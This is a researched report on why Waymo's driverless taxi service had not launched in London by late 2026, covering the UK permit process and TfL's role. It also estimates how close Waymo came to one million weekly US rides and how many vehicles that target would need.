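Waymo gave more precise dates at an event at London's Transport Museum on 28 January. It planned a pilot in April and a full public service as early as September, Road Safety GB reported in *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Both dates depended on the government. Coast FM's report a day later mentioned the fourth quarter, so September was probably the earliest date Waymo hoped for and the end of the year was its real deadline.

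On 14 April, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars had begun driving themselves in London with trained specialists at the wheel, a more modest step than a pilot with passengers. Before that, the company had tested the system on a closed course, and local drivers had driven tens of thousands of miles manually. Engineers used those miles to train the software in a simulated London. Waymo still expected to offer driverless rides "this year".

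These supervised tests began six months after the October announcement, although Transport Topics may have counted the mapping drives as tests. Waymo did not need a permit for them, because British law lets companies test automated vehicles on public roads if the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a qualified person is ready to take control. Waymo was therefore behind its own timetable before London's regulators had a decision to make.

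Waymo does not seem to have announced any driverless tests in London. The government's code of practice allows tests with an empty driver's seat, as long as someone inside or outside the car is ready and able to take control.

In September, when it had hoped to open in London, Waymo published a "Vision for London" and wrote that it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". Popa (2026), in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*, contrasted this with the United States, where Waymo opened in four new cities in the same two weeks.

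### How a driverless taxi gets permission in Britain

Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024, but the government does not intend to bring all of it into force until the second half of 2027. Once the Act is fully in force, one company will be responsible for the car's driving system, and an operator will deal with problems during journeys with nobody in the driving seat. The same company can fill both roles.

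The government wanted the first services to start sooner, so on 10 June 2025 it announced that it would bring forward the part of the Act that creates permits for an "automated passenger service" (APS). This would allow small pilots to begin in spring 2026. The regulations took effect on 15 May 2026, just within the government's deadline for opening the scheme. Companies could apply from that date, as Connick (2026) confirmed in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the Department for Transport to the London Assembly.

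A company needs approval from three public bodies to run a taxi-like pilot in London. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), describes their roles.

The Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) decides whether the car can drive itself safely and legally. If it can, the government adds it to a list kept under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The listing may cover only certain streets or exclude certain weather, such as snow.

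The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles the APS permit on behalf of the transport secretary. DVSA's *Apply for an Automated Passenger Service (APS) Permit* requires applicants to provide plans for operations, safety and incidents, evidence of their finances, and an explanation of how they will protect passengers and serve disabled people. DVSA then checks the documents, visits the operation and inspects the vehicles. It also consults the police, other emergency services and the authorities responsible for the roads. It can do much of this while the VCA is still assessing the car.

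Transport for London (TfL), the public body that licenses taxis and private hire vehicles in the capital, must consent before DVSA can grant the permit. TfL must answer yes or no within six weeks of a formal request from DVSA. If it refuses, it must give written reasons, and the application ends. The Act gives the company no specific right of appeal. If TfL does not answer in time, or refuses without giving reasons, the law treats that as consent.

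TfL can consider the effect on London, including how many vehicles there would be, where they would operate and what they would do between trips. It does not have to judge whether the car drives safely, because the national agencies do that.

### How much control TfL has

TfL does not issue the permit, so it cannot write conditions into it. Wright reported that Christina Calderato, TfL's director of strategy, told the London Assembly's transport committee that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". DVSA monitors the service and can suspend or withdraw the permit without TfL's agreement.

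But TfL has more influence than this suggests. The government encourages companies to discuss their plans with the local authority before the formal request. Those discussions have no time limit, and the company can still change its proposal, so TfL can say what it would accept. TfL also gets another say if the company later wants to add vehicles to its permit. Waymo usually starts small in a city and then expands, so TfL could influence each increase in its London fleet. This is weaker than a licensing power, but it could work much like a cap on the number of cars.

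Connick wrote that the arrangement followed the advice of the Law Commissions, which review the law in Britain. They had found that the existing licensing categories did not suit driverless cars. For example, a private hire car differs from a car-club car in having a driver, but that distinction disappears if a shared car can drive itself to the customer's destination. The Commissions also wanted consistent national standards and expertise.

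TfL agreed in evidence to Parliament that the current taxi and private hire laws could not manage the arrival of automated vehicles, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL warns of major regulatory gaps as autonomous vehicle rollout draws closer* (2025). The disagreement is over who should run the new system.

The Assembly's transport committee, elected members who scrutinize transport in the capital, wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleets when the full Act takes effect. Sadiq Khan, the Mayor of London, was also lobbying for more powers and had raised the possibility of a cap, according to a Guardian report cited in EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). Connick wrote in June that the government had no plans to change the roles but would keep them under review.

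### The Uber and Wayve service

On 3 September 2026 Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying passengers in London. The cars still had humans behind the wheel, as the headline of CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) made clear. Some other coverage made it sound as if driverless taxis had arrived. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) called them driverless in its headline, and Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) called the service the city's first self-driving taxi service.

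Uber and Wayve did not use the new permit. TfL had licensed the cars in August as private hire vehicles, the category for ordinary minicabs that passengers book in advance (Ingham, 2026, *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*). Wayve had 15 of these licenses. By law, a private hire car must have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

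| | Private hire license | APS permit |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | TfL | DVSA, on behalf of the transport secretary |
| Human driver | Required | Not required |
| What TfL does | Licenses the car and the driver | Gives or refuses consent |
| Use in London by 1 November 2026 | Uber and Wayve, with up to 15 cars | No known service |

The driver in each Uber and Wayve car holds a TfL license and is responsible for the vehicle, even when the software is steering. The government does not consider a car on trial under a responsible driver to be "self-driving", so the service would not count as a driverless launch in London even if Waymo had run it.

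With a driver in the car, the company can start service before the VCA has found the car safe without one. The driver can also help if a passenger falls ill or the car gets stuck, though passengers may not notice much difference between a supervised self-driving car and one with no driver. Uber and Wayve had been open about starting with a driver present, according to a committee statement quoted by Highways Magazine.

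Waymo could have explored the same route, because the private hire system remains open to companies testing automated vehicles. It might then have carried paying Londoners in 2026, but it would still have missed its target. In American cities, it also normally removes the safety driver before inviting the public.

The third operator was no closer to a driverless service. Freenow, a ride-hailing app owned by Lyft, and the Chinese company Baidu began testing in Brent, northwest London, on 28 July with safety operators in the cars. They expect public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless.

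### Rival explanations for the delay

One explanation is that TfL was slow to publish guidance on what it would require before giving its consent. Companies wanted this guidance, and TfL had said it would publish it. In July, Calderato said that TfL was not "in a rush to get the guidelines out", according to Popa. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recorded that TfL had still not given a date.

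Waymo could have applied from 15 May without guidance from TfL, because the law does not require any, and TfL could not have blocked the application just by failing to answer. But applying without knowing TfL's criteria would risk a refusal, which would end the application. It would also annoy TfL, whose consent Waymo would need again whenever it wanted more cars. Waymo therefore had good reasons to wait, so the lack of guidance could delay a launch.

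On 24 July the trade association techUK (2026) wrote that self-driving services would reach London that year, pending TfL's approval of "the pilot applications now under consideration". That is hard to reconcile with Wright's report that nobody had formally applied to DVSA by October, though techUK may have meant informal discussions or requests to the VCA. If Wright is right, TfL had not yet received any formal request that it could delay.

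TfL and the Mayor's office defended their caution. At an Assembly hearing before the planned September launch, Seb Dance, Khan's deputy for transport, called the opportunities from automated vehicles "unproven". It also became clear at the hearing that TfL's consent was not guaranteed, according to OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord*. TfL wrote in a statement of its approach that it was still uncertain about companies' preferred vehicle designs and types of service. It had worked on the subject for years and in 2019 published guidance for trials in London.

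*Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026), a report for The Londoner, gave a more complicated explanation: "infighting at TfL, tech hiccups and a power struggle in City Hall". The report appeared on 10 September, a week after Uber and Wayve held a launch party. The first invitations had promised to celebrate "autonomous rides in the city for the first time".

The technical part of Kersley's explanation has some support. The VCA had not completed a listing for any operator's car by late August, according to Popa, and TfL has no role in that decision. London is also a difficult place to drive, with a medieval street plan and large numbers of buses, cyclists and pedestrians who cross anywhere. The Assembly's committee heard that automated vehicles sometimes hesitated or made unexpected maneuvers. Waymo has not published results from its London tests, so none of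 this proves that its system was performing badly there.

Outsiders can't easily check the claim of infighting at TfL, but the politics at City Hall are more visible. The Assembly cannot refuse a permit, but TfL planned to draw on the committee's recommendations when it wrote its guidance. The committee did not publish them until October, which may explain part of the wait. In August its chair, Caroline Russell, said the committee still had many questions about protecting passengers and did not expect TfL to approve fully driverless services yet, according to TaxiPoint. TfL would have found it awkward to publish encouraging guidance a few weeks before a critical report.

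The national government may also have become less eager. Wright, linking to a Financial Times article, said Keir Starmer's government had strongly supported robotaxis but its successor, led by Andy Burnham, seemed uneasy about the pace. Wright thought that under the timetable agreed in 2025, robotaxis should already have been running.

Slow guidance is probably the main reason Waymo had not applied by October. It does not explain the earlier part of the delay well, because Waymo's cars only began driving themselves under supervision in mid-April. Even with guidance in May, Waymo would have had about four months to finish testing, get its car listed, obtain a permit and open by September, so its January timetable left almost no room for setbacks.

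### What drivers, safety specialists and Londoners said

Private hire drivers told the committee that they were "desperately worried for their livelihoods", Russell wrote in its report. The committee asked TfL to seek funding and a fair transition for drivers, and called for plans to retrain them or move them into other work. More than 380,000 people in the United Kingdom have taxi or private hire licenses, according to GB News' *London watchdog investigates robotaxi plans amid public safety concerns*. A pilot with a few dozen cars would threaten few of them, but drivers are worried about what would follow.

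Waymo's safety case relied on its American record. In April it reported 92% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the places where it operates. The committee was not convinced that American results would apply to London's roads. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency when robotaxis arrived there and questioned the companies' safety claims.

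Some safety specialists were more favorable. In Waymo's October announcement, James Gibson, executive director of Road Safety GB, an organization for road safety professionals, supported a gradual introduction of automated vehicles. He argued that they could make roads much safer by removing the human driver.

Disabled passengers could gain or lose from driverless taxis, depending on what help they need. In the same announcement, Robin Spinks of the Royal National Institute of Blind People looked forward to blind and partially sighted people being able to travel spontaneously. But according to the committee, the vehicles on trial in London cannot take wheelchairs, and without a driver nobody would be there to help an older or disabled passenger get in. It also wanted better plans for passengers who are assaulted, coerced or taken ill during a ride, and for dealing with the emergency services.

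Thomas Ableman, a former TfL strategy director, told the committee that asking whether the cars were safe had distracted people from asking "whether they are useful". GB News' *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* reported his comments alongside transport experts' warnings about traffic. A taxi without passengers takes up as much road as a full one, and the committee recommended that operators report how many miles their cars drive with nobody aboard.

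The committee concluded that it had not heard enough evidence for London to welcome these services. A YouGov survey of 1,053 Londoners, conducted for the committee in June, found 42% opposed to automated passenger vehicles and 29% in favor. It also found that 29% were likely to use them. The survey gave TfL little political reason to hurry, though opinion could change once people have tried the cars. On 3 December the London Assembly's *Research required on other uses for autonomous vehicle technology* (2026) called on the Mayor and TfL to study how public transport could use the technology instead.

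### What remained before the first paid driverless ride

Waymo still needed an APS permit, which DVSA could grant only if TfL consented to the service. It also needed a VCA listing for its car, if it had not obtained one since August. Even then, it would have to take its specialists out of the driver's seat.

Timing alone makes a launch in 2026 very unlikely. DVSA asks for TfL's consent only once it is satisfied that an application can proceed. If DVSA had asked on 6 December, TfL could have taken until 16 January 2027 to reply. TfL could legally answer sooner, but it had shown no sign of wanting to. If the delay continues into the second half of 2027, Waymo may have to launch under the full Act, which would replace the VCA's present list with a new authorization system.

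## How close did Waymo come to one million rides a week?

Waymo was probably still well short of one million rides a week in autumn 2026. As of 6 December, its latest public figure appeared to be one from mid-November, of more than half a million a week. Outside estimates and ride data from California suggest the actual number that autumn was higher, at roughly 550,000 to 700,000.

### Waymo's weekly figures in 2026

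Waymo gave its first figure of the year on 2 February, reporting more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. In late March it wrote on X that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. On Alphabet's April earnings call, Pichai told investors that Waymo had passed 500,000 and had doubled its weekly rides in less than a year.

The figure had not changed by late May, when the Miami Herald reported that Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week and still aimed to pass one million paid rides a week.

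Waymo then gave no new weekly figure for almost six months. Pichai did not include one in his prepared remarks in July, and FutureSearch found none on the October call. After the October results, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) instead reported that Waymo's cars had driven more than 300 million miles without a driver. At the end of October, the only weekly ride figure in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) was from February.

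Alphabet's accounts do not show how fast Waymo is growing, because the company reports Waymo's revenue as part of "Other Bets", a group that also includes internet services. According to Hong, the group's revenue was $372 million in the third quarter, up only 8% from a year earlier. A decline elsewhere in the group could be hiding faster growth at Waymo.

Waymo gave its next ride figure in response to California's ban on its freeway driving. On 17 November, spokesperson Dana Gallagher said that the service on surface streets was still providing more than half a million trips a week, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting. A day later, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributed the same figure to the company.

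Alphabet's silence in July is fairly easy to understand, because Waymo's rides in California had been falling since the spring. Its silence on the October call is harder to explain, because Waymo had just had its busiest month ever in the state. The national total may have grown since April, but not by enough to reach another round number worth announcing.

### How fast rides had to grow

To reach one million weekly rides by 31 December, Waymo had to multiply its February weekly rides by 2.5 in a little over 47 weeks, which would take steady growth of just under 2% a week.

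At first Waymo seemed to be growing faster than the target required. It took a little over seven weeks to go from 400,000 to 500,000 weekly rides, or about 3% growth a week. At that rate it would have passed one million in early September. If growth had slowed to 1.8% a week after March, Waymo would still have met the target.

The 3% is probably too high, though, because the February figure was "more than" 400,000. If Waymo was providing 450,000 rides a week then, it grew only about 1.4% a week until late March. That would be similar to its pace over the previous year, when it took about 11 months to go from 250,000 to 500,000. To reach one million, Waymo needed to double again in about nine months.

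The table compares each disclosed weekly ride count with the count Waymo needed on that date to be on course for one million, assuming steady growth from 400,000.

| Date in 2026 | Weekly rides disclosed | Who gave the figure | Needed to be on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | More than 400,000 | Waymo, in its funding announcement | 400,000 |
| Late March | 500,000 | Waymo, on X | 460,000 |
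| Late April | More than 500,000 | Pichai, on the earnings call | 510,000 |
| Late May | 500,000 | Waymo, in the Miami Herald | 540,000 |
| 22 July | None | – | 640,000 |
| 28 October | None | – | 840,000 |
| 17 November | More than 500,000 | Dana Gallagher, Waymo spokesperson | 890,000 |

Waymo was ahead of schedule in March and roughly on schedule in April. After that, its published figure for weekly rides did not change, while the number it needed to stay on schedule kept rising.

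If Waymo was providing 500,000 rides a week on 17 November, it needed to grow by about 12% a week to double that in the just over six weeks left in the year. If it was providing 700,000, it needed about 6% a week, twice the rate estimated from its round numbers for February and March.

### Why the November figure is a minimum

"More than half a million" rides a week could mean 510,000 or 800,000. Waymo has given minimums like this before when the real number was noticeably higher. Its *2025 year in review* (2025) reports over one million rides a month since the spring, but also a total of over 14 million for the year so far, which averages about 1.2 million a month even with the slower early months included.

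Mileage milestones can also be out of date by the time they are reported. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June, according to Sataua. FutureSearch's figures show them adding about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter, so they should have passed 300 million by late August, two months before Fraga reported that milestone.

In the November statement, Gallagher was talking about surface streets, because Waymo had just paused its freeway rides. The figure may have been the company's usual number for the whole service, or it may have left out trips that normally used freeways, in which case Waymo's total before the pause was even higher.

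But the real number was probably not well above 750,000. Waymo had announced reaching 250,000, 400,000 and 500,000 weekly rides, so it would probably have announced 750,000 too. The lack of an announcement is weaker evidence against 600,000, because Waymo might not have thought that figure worth announcing.

### California's ride counts

The CPUC's data are the best check on Waymo's statements. Waymo has to report its California rides to the regulator, which publishes them by quarter, so the company cannot skip a disappointing period. The numbers still come from Waymo, so they are not an independent count.

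Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was its highest monthly total in the state. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses figures from Robotaxi Tracker, a website that compiles the regulator's data.

| Period in 2026 | California rides per week |
|---|---|
| April | 330,400 |
| June | About 315,000 |
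| July and August | About 288,000 |
| September | About 357,000 |

September's record was partly a recovery from a poor summer. Rides that month were about 24% above July and August, but Waymo's California total for the whole third quarter was 4.08 million, 3% fewer than in the second. Hubbard noted that the dip coincided with an earlier pause in freeway rides, which Waymo began to lift at the end of July.

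April is a better starting point for judging growth because it was the previous weekly peak. California rides in September were only about 8% above that level, while Waymo's national total had to grow by about 50% over the same five months to stay on course for one million. California did not have to grow that fast, because new cities could also add rides, but it was Waymo's largest market, so slow growth there meant other cities had to add many more.

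Waymo's results look better compared with 2025. Rides were up 50% from a year earlier in September and 53% for the whole quarter. Hubbard considered the September comparison fairer, because protests in Los Angeles had depressed ridership in the summer of 2025. Growth of 50% a year is fast for a transport business, but at that rate Waymo would need more than two years to multiply its rides by 2.5, rather than the 11 months its target allowed.

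California's growth had also slowed in the first quarter, according to an earlier analysis that Hubbard cited, while Waymo's national figure seemed to jump by about 25%. The new cities may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because four of them opened in late February and were still admitting riders by invitation. The difference is another reason to doubt that Waymo was growing by 3% a week at the time.

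### What the California data leave out

The public data give a total for the state but not for each city. Waymo's filing lists the census tracts (small districts used for population statistics) in its reporting area, but the number of trips in each one is redacted, so outsiders cannot use it to see how many rides came from the Bay Area or Los Angeles, or how many San Diego added in September.

The reporting area grew from 1,796 tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. It follows the territory that the CPUC approved in August, which includes places where Waymo had not yet started service. Sacramento County is included, for example, although the city of Sacramento had no public rides.

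The figures also stop at the end of September, so they don't show whether growth continued in October or how many rides Waymo lost after it paused freeway trips in November. They count all driverless rides, which could include some unpaid ones.

### Estimating the national total

Dividing the California count by California's share of all rides gives a rough estimate of Waymo's national total. Waymo does not publish that share, but there are two ways to estimate it.

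The first estimate uses the April figures. California had 330,400 rides a week in April and the national total was just over 500,000, so California's share was at most about two-thirds. If that share was the same in September, the national total was about 540,000.

The share had probably fallen by then, because since April Waymo had added four cities, only one of them in California, and had let everyone book in Dallas and Houston. The estimate of 540,000 is therefore more likely too low than too high.

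The second method uses the size of the fleet. Bloomberg published approximate numbers of cars by city on 1 September. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), a post on Herger's blog The Last Driver License Holder, reproduced them with Waymo as the source. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, out of at least 3,800 nationwide. With the few dozen in San Diego, California had about 55% of the fleet. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo provided about 650,000 rides a week nationally in September.

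California's share of mileage was similar. Hubbard's data imply that Waymo drove about 2.2 million miles a week there in the second quarter, 56% of the national figure that FutureSearch used. But a car can drive many miles without completing many rides, so this is better evidence for the estimate of where the cars were than for the estimate of how many people they carried.

Cars outside California were probably less busy on average. In September, Waymo still accepted only invited riders in San Antonio, Denver and Tampa, and it relied on Uber for its customers in Austin and Atlanta. So 650,000 weekly rides is probably near the top of the plausible range for that month.

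The California data cannot determine the national total, but they make it very unlikely that Waymo reached one million weekly rides in September. It would have needed about 643,000 weekly rides outside California, nearly four times as many as in April. Each of its roughly 1,700 cars outside California would have had to complete more than twice as many rides as a car in California, Waymo's most established large market after Phoenix.

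Starting from 650,000 rides a week in mid-September, Waymo would have needed to grow about 3% a week to reach one million by the end of the year. At that rate, it would have been providing well over 800,000 rides a week by mid-November, and "more than half a million" would have been a strange way to describe that number.

### Outside estimates

The blog post that reproduced Bloomberg's fleet numbers gave a much higher total of around four million Waymo rides a month nationally. That is about 920,000 a week, which would have put the company close to its target by the beginning of September.

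Herger attributed 1.4 million rides a month and just under a third of Waymo's cars to the Bay Area, then scaled the rides up to the whole fleet. Like the second method above, this assumes that cars are equally busy everywhere.

The main problem with the estimate is that it attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area, when that figure is almost certainly the total for all of California. The state's weekly rate in April works out to about 1.4 million rides over 30 days, and the Bay Area cannot have provided all of them while more than 900 cars were working in Los Angeles. Dividing by California's 55% share of the fleet, instead of the Bay Area's third, lowers the estimate to about 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week, which fits the other evidence much better.

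FutureSearch estimated that Waymo was providing between 550,000 and 700,000 paid rides a week in late November. It started from the 500,000 Waymo announced in March and looked for signs of growth since then. Weekly driverless miles had risen about 50%, from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by 24 November. The fleet had grown 16% between June and November, from 3,871 vehicles to 4,488.

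Waymo would have been providing about 580,000 rides a week if rides had grown only as fast as its fleet, and about 750,000 if they had grown as fast as its miles driven. Data from California suggest that the mileage-based estimate deserves less weight. Waymo drove 18% more miles there in the third quarter than in the second but provided 3% fewer rides, because so much of the extra driving was without passengers. The average passenger trip also lengthened from 3.93 to 4.25 miles. FutureSearch recognized that its mileage figures included repositioning, testing and longer freeway routes, and the top of its range is below what mileage alone would suggest.

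FutureSearch also forecast the number of weekly rides that Waymo or Alphabet will report around the next earnings call, in late January or early February 2027. Its median forecast was 650,000. It gave a 25% chance that the number would exceed 780,000 and a 10% chance that it would exceed 880,000, so the chance of reaching one million was below 10%.

FutureSearch is forecasting what Waymo will announce, which may differ from what it achieves. If Waymo repeated "over half a million", the reported figure would be near the bottom of FutureSearch's range even if the company was providing 650,000 rides a week. The forecast also depends on judgments about how Waymo chooses its round numbers, so it is weaker evidence than the California count. But its central estimate is close to the fleet method's, and both are well below one million.

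### The last weeks of the year

On 6 December, Waymo had 25 days left to reach one million rides a week by New Year's Eve. Even from 700,000, the top of FutureSearch's current range, it would have to grow by about 10% a week. In September, when freeway access was returning, Waymo's California rides were about 24% above their July and August average. It would now need a larger increase than that nationwide, in less time and with its freeway rides paused.

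Storms also forced Waymo to stop service in the Bay Area on 23 November, and the company began gradually restarting it two days later, according to FutureSearch. New Hyundai vehicles were due to join the fleet in December, but they would have had only a few weeks to add rides before the end of the year.

If Waymo reached a million rides in one busy holiday week, the CPUC's figures might not show the peak even in California, because Hubbard's weekly numbers for the state are averages over a month or more. Hubbard published the third-quarter data on 25 November, eight weeks after the quarter ended. If the next release takes as long, the December total for California will appear in late February 2027, probably after Alphabet's earnings call.

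## How many cars and how much money would one million weekly rides take?

Waymo would need roughly 6,000 to 8,000 cars to provide one million rides a week, unless each car gave many more rides than in 2026. It had about 4,500 cars in November. It raised $21 billion during the year, so it could easily afford the additional cars, but it put new vehicles into service much more slowly than they arrived in the country.

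### Rides per car

The number of rides per car per day is a rough measure of how heavily Waymo uses its fleet. In February, Waymo provided about 400,000 rides a week with about 3,000 cars, or about 19 rides per car per day. In October, it had about 4,000 cars and its latest public figure was still 500,000 rides a week, which gives about 18.

If each car completes 18 rides a day, one million rides a week would take about 8,000 cars. With 4,000 cars, each would have to complete 36 rides a day, or one every 40 minutes around the clock.

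One car probably could not complete 36 rides a day. In California, Waymo's cars drove 8.2 miles per completed ride in the third quarter, including the driving between passengers. At that ratio, 36 rides would mean about 290 miles a day. If the car averaged 15 miles per hour in city traffic (an assumption), it would be moving for more than 19 hours a day. That would leave less than five hours for charging and cleaning, and the car would need passengers in the middle of the night.

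The answer also depends on how many cars Waymo started with. Road to Autonomy's *Waymo Accelerates Multi-City Rollout and Targets 1M Weekly Rides* (2026) put the fleet at roughly 2,500 vehicles at the end of February, not 3,000. Each car would then have completed 23 rides a day, and at that rate 6,250 cars could provide one million rides a week. But a smaller fleet in February would also mean that Waymo's cars became noticeably less busy during the year.

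| Period in 2026 | Cars | Weekly rides | Rides per vehicle per day | Cars needed for one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Waymo's fleet figure | 3,000 | 400,000 | 19 | 7,500 |
| February, lower fleet estimate | 2,500 | 400,000 | 23 | 6,250 |
| September, California only | 2,100 | 357,000 | 24 | 5,900 |
| October | 4,000 | 500,000 | 18 | 8,000 |
| November, FutureSearch's figures | 4,488 | 550,000 to 700,000 | 18 to 22 | 6,400 to 8,200 |

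The October row probably understates how busy the cars were, because 500,000 was a minimum. The California row probably overstates it, because the city fleet sizes it uses, listed by The Last Driver License Holder, are also minimums.

All of these averages cover the whole fleet, including cars that are charging, in the workshop or out testing. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at a single depot at around 2:30 on a Wednesday afternoon. Waymo had a little over 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area in September, so about a sixth of the local fleet may have been parked there. If a sixth of all Waymo's cars are out of service at any time, a fleet average of 18 rides a day means about 22 rides a day for each car in service. A bigger fleet would also have cars out of service, so the whole-fleet average is still the right one for estimating how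 many cars Waymo needs.

### The fleet during 2026

The latest available count of Waymo's fleet is FutureSearch's November figure of 4,488 vehicles, up from 3,871 in June. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) gave a similar range of 4,000 to 4,500 in October.

Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November. Its weekly rides grew by 38% to 75% over the same period, if FutureSearch's estimate of current rides is right. Most of the growth in rides could have come from having more cars.

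In *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, published by the news site Semafor on 19 October, DiMauro (2026) reported that Waymo wanted to expand its fleet from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027. It planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to the Reuters summary in KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. Waymo did not immediately respond to Reuters.

At 18 rides per car a day, one million weekly rides would take almost exactly 8,000 cars, so the fleet and ride targets are consistent in principle. But a car that joins the fleet in the last week of December would add very little to that year's ride count. To have a realistic chance of reaching the ride target, Waymo needed most of those cars on the road by early autumn.

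Waymo was also far behind on vehicles. To get from 4,488 to 8,000, it would have to add about 3,500 in roughly the last five weeks of the year, after adding only 617 in the five months since June.

The 8,000 may refer to all the vehicles Waymo owns, including those it has not yet put into service. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February, nearly all of them Jaguars, and expected to have imported about 5,000 new vans by the end of the year, for a total of about 8,000. If Waymo arrived at the number this way, it could reach 8,000 vehicles with thousands of them not yet in service.

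Waymo also spread its cars very unevenly. On 1 September it had more than 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. The eight cities it had opened since early February shared only about 500 cars among them:

- Nashville and Dallas had about 100 each.
- Orlando and Houston had a little over 50 each.
- San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had a few dozen each.

Eight new cities with a combined 500 cars, each car completing 18 rides a day, would provide about 63,000 rides a week. That is roughly a tenth of the extra 600,000 Waymo needed after February, which is why opening new cities added so little to the ride total.

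### The Jaguar, the Zeekr and the Hyundai

In early 2026, most Waymo riders traveled in the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric car that Waymo fits with its own sensors and computers. Jaguar stopped making the I-Pace in December 2024, so Waymo can replace worn-out cars only from existing stock or with another model.

Its main replacement is the Ojai, a four-seat electric minivan that Zeekr, a brand of the Chinese carmaker Geely, builds in Ningbo. Waymo and Geely announced their partnership in 2021. Engineers in Gothenburg, Sweden, developed the van as a robotaxi, with a flat floor and wide sliding doors.

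Waymo introduced the Ojai to the public slowly. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported that selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix could take it from 28 May. Just over 100 Ojais carried passengers at first, and more than 300 did by early August. Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026) explained that those rides were free because Waymo did not yet have permission to charge for them. On 14 August, the CPUC approved paid rides in the Ojai and, in the same decision, allowed Waymo into San Diego and Sacramento.

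Five days later, Washenko (2026) reported the full rollout in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Riders in those cities cannot request an Ojai, but the app may send them one. By 7 October, Ojais slightly outnumbered Jaguars for the first time at the San Francisco depot that Herger watches.

Using shipping records from the data company ImportGenius, Forbes counted more than 3,200 Zeekr vans that had arrived through the Port of Los Angeles since 2024, including more than 2,600 in the first seven months of 2026. Waymo has not confirmed the number, but Zeekr has no other known American customer for the van. The total could be higher, because ImportGenius counted only documents that named Zeekr or the model.

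That is about 370 vans a month, three times as fast as Waymo's fleet grew between June and November. Some of the difference may be Jaguars leaving the fleet as Ojais joined it, but many vans were clearly not yet in service. In August, Gizmodo's *Waymo Is Bringing Chinese EVs to American Streets* cited an Electrek report of more than 600 finished Ojais parked outside Waymo's factory in Mesa, Arizona. Those and the 300 or so in service make about 900 vans, which leaves more than 2,000 that were waiting for equipment, in testing or parked elsewhere.

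Waymo installs the driving system at a 239,000-square-foot plant in Mesa that it runs with the car parts company Magna, according to Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025). It does not seem to have disclosed how many vans the plant finishes each week. Axios' *Waymo's cheaper robotaxis collide with China crackdown* (2026) reported at the start of September that Ojai production there was increasing quickly. The 600 finished vans outside suggest that the factory was not the only bottleneck in August, because they were ready but not yet in service. California's approval had come just days or weeks earlier, which may explain why many of them were still waiting.

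Waymo's third vehicle is the Hyundai Ioniq 5, which Hyundai builds in Georgia. In February, AutoTechInsight (2026) relayed a report that Hyundai planned to supply 50,000 of them by 2028 in a deal potentially worth $2.5 billion, or $50,000 per car. Stumpf noted that Hyundai has since spoken of "tens of thousands". But Herger wrote in October that people had spotted very few of them, and they were not due to join the fleet until December. The Ioniq 5 therefore hardly affects whether Waymo can meet a target at the end of 2026, though it matters a great deal for reaching 20,000 cars in 2027.

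### Tariffs and rules on Chinese vehicles

The United States charges very high tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Carscoops' *Google's Waymo Is Paying 127.5% Tariffs To Fill Its Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) set out Forbes' estimate of what this does to the price of an Ojai:

| Cost of one Ojai | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Van, as declared to customs | $38,000 |
| Tariff at 127.5% | $48,500 |
| Waymo's sensors, computers and software | $25,000 |
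| Total before labor | About $111,500 |

The tariff on an Ojai is more than the price of the van itself, though sources disagree on the rate. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) used 102.5%, which brings the van to about $78,000 before Waymo adds its equipment. At either rate, the Ojai is far cheaper than a Jaguar robotaxi, which outside estimates put at around $200,000. Waymo has imported the vans despite the tariff.

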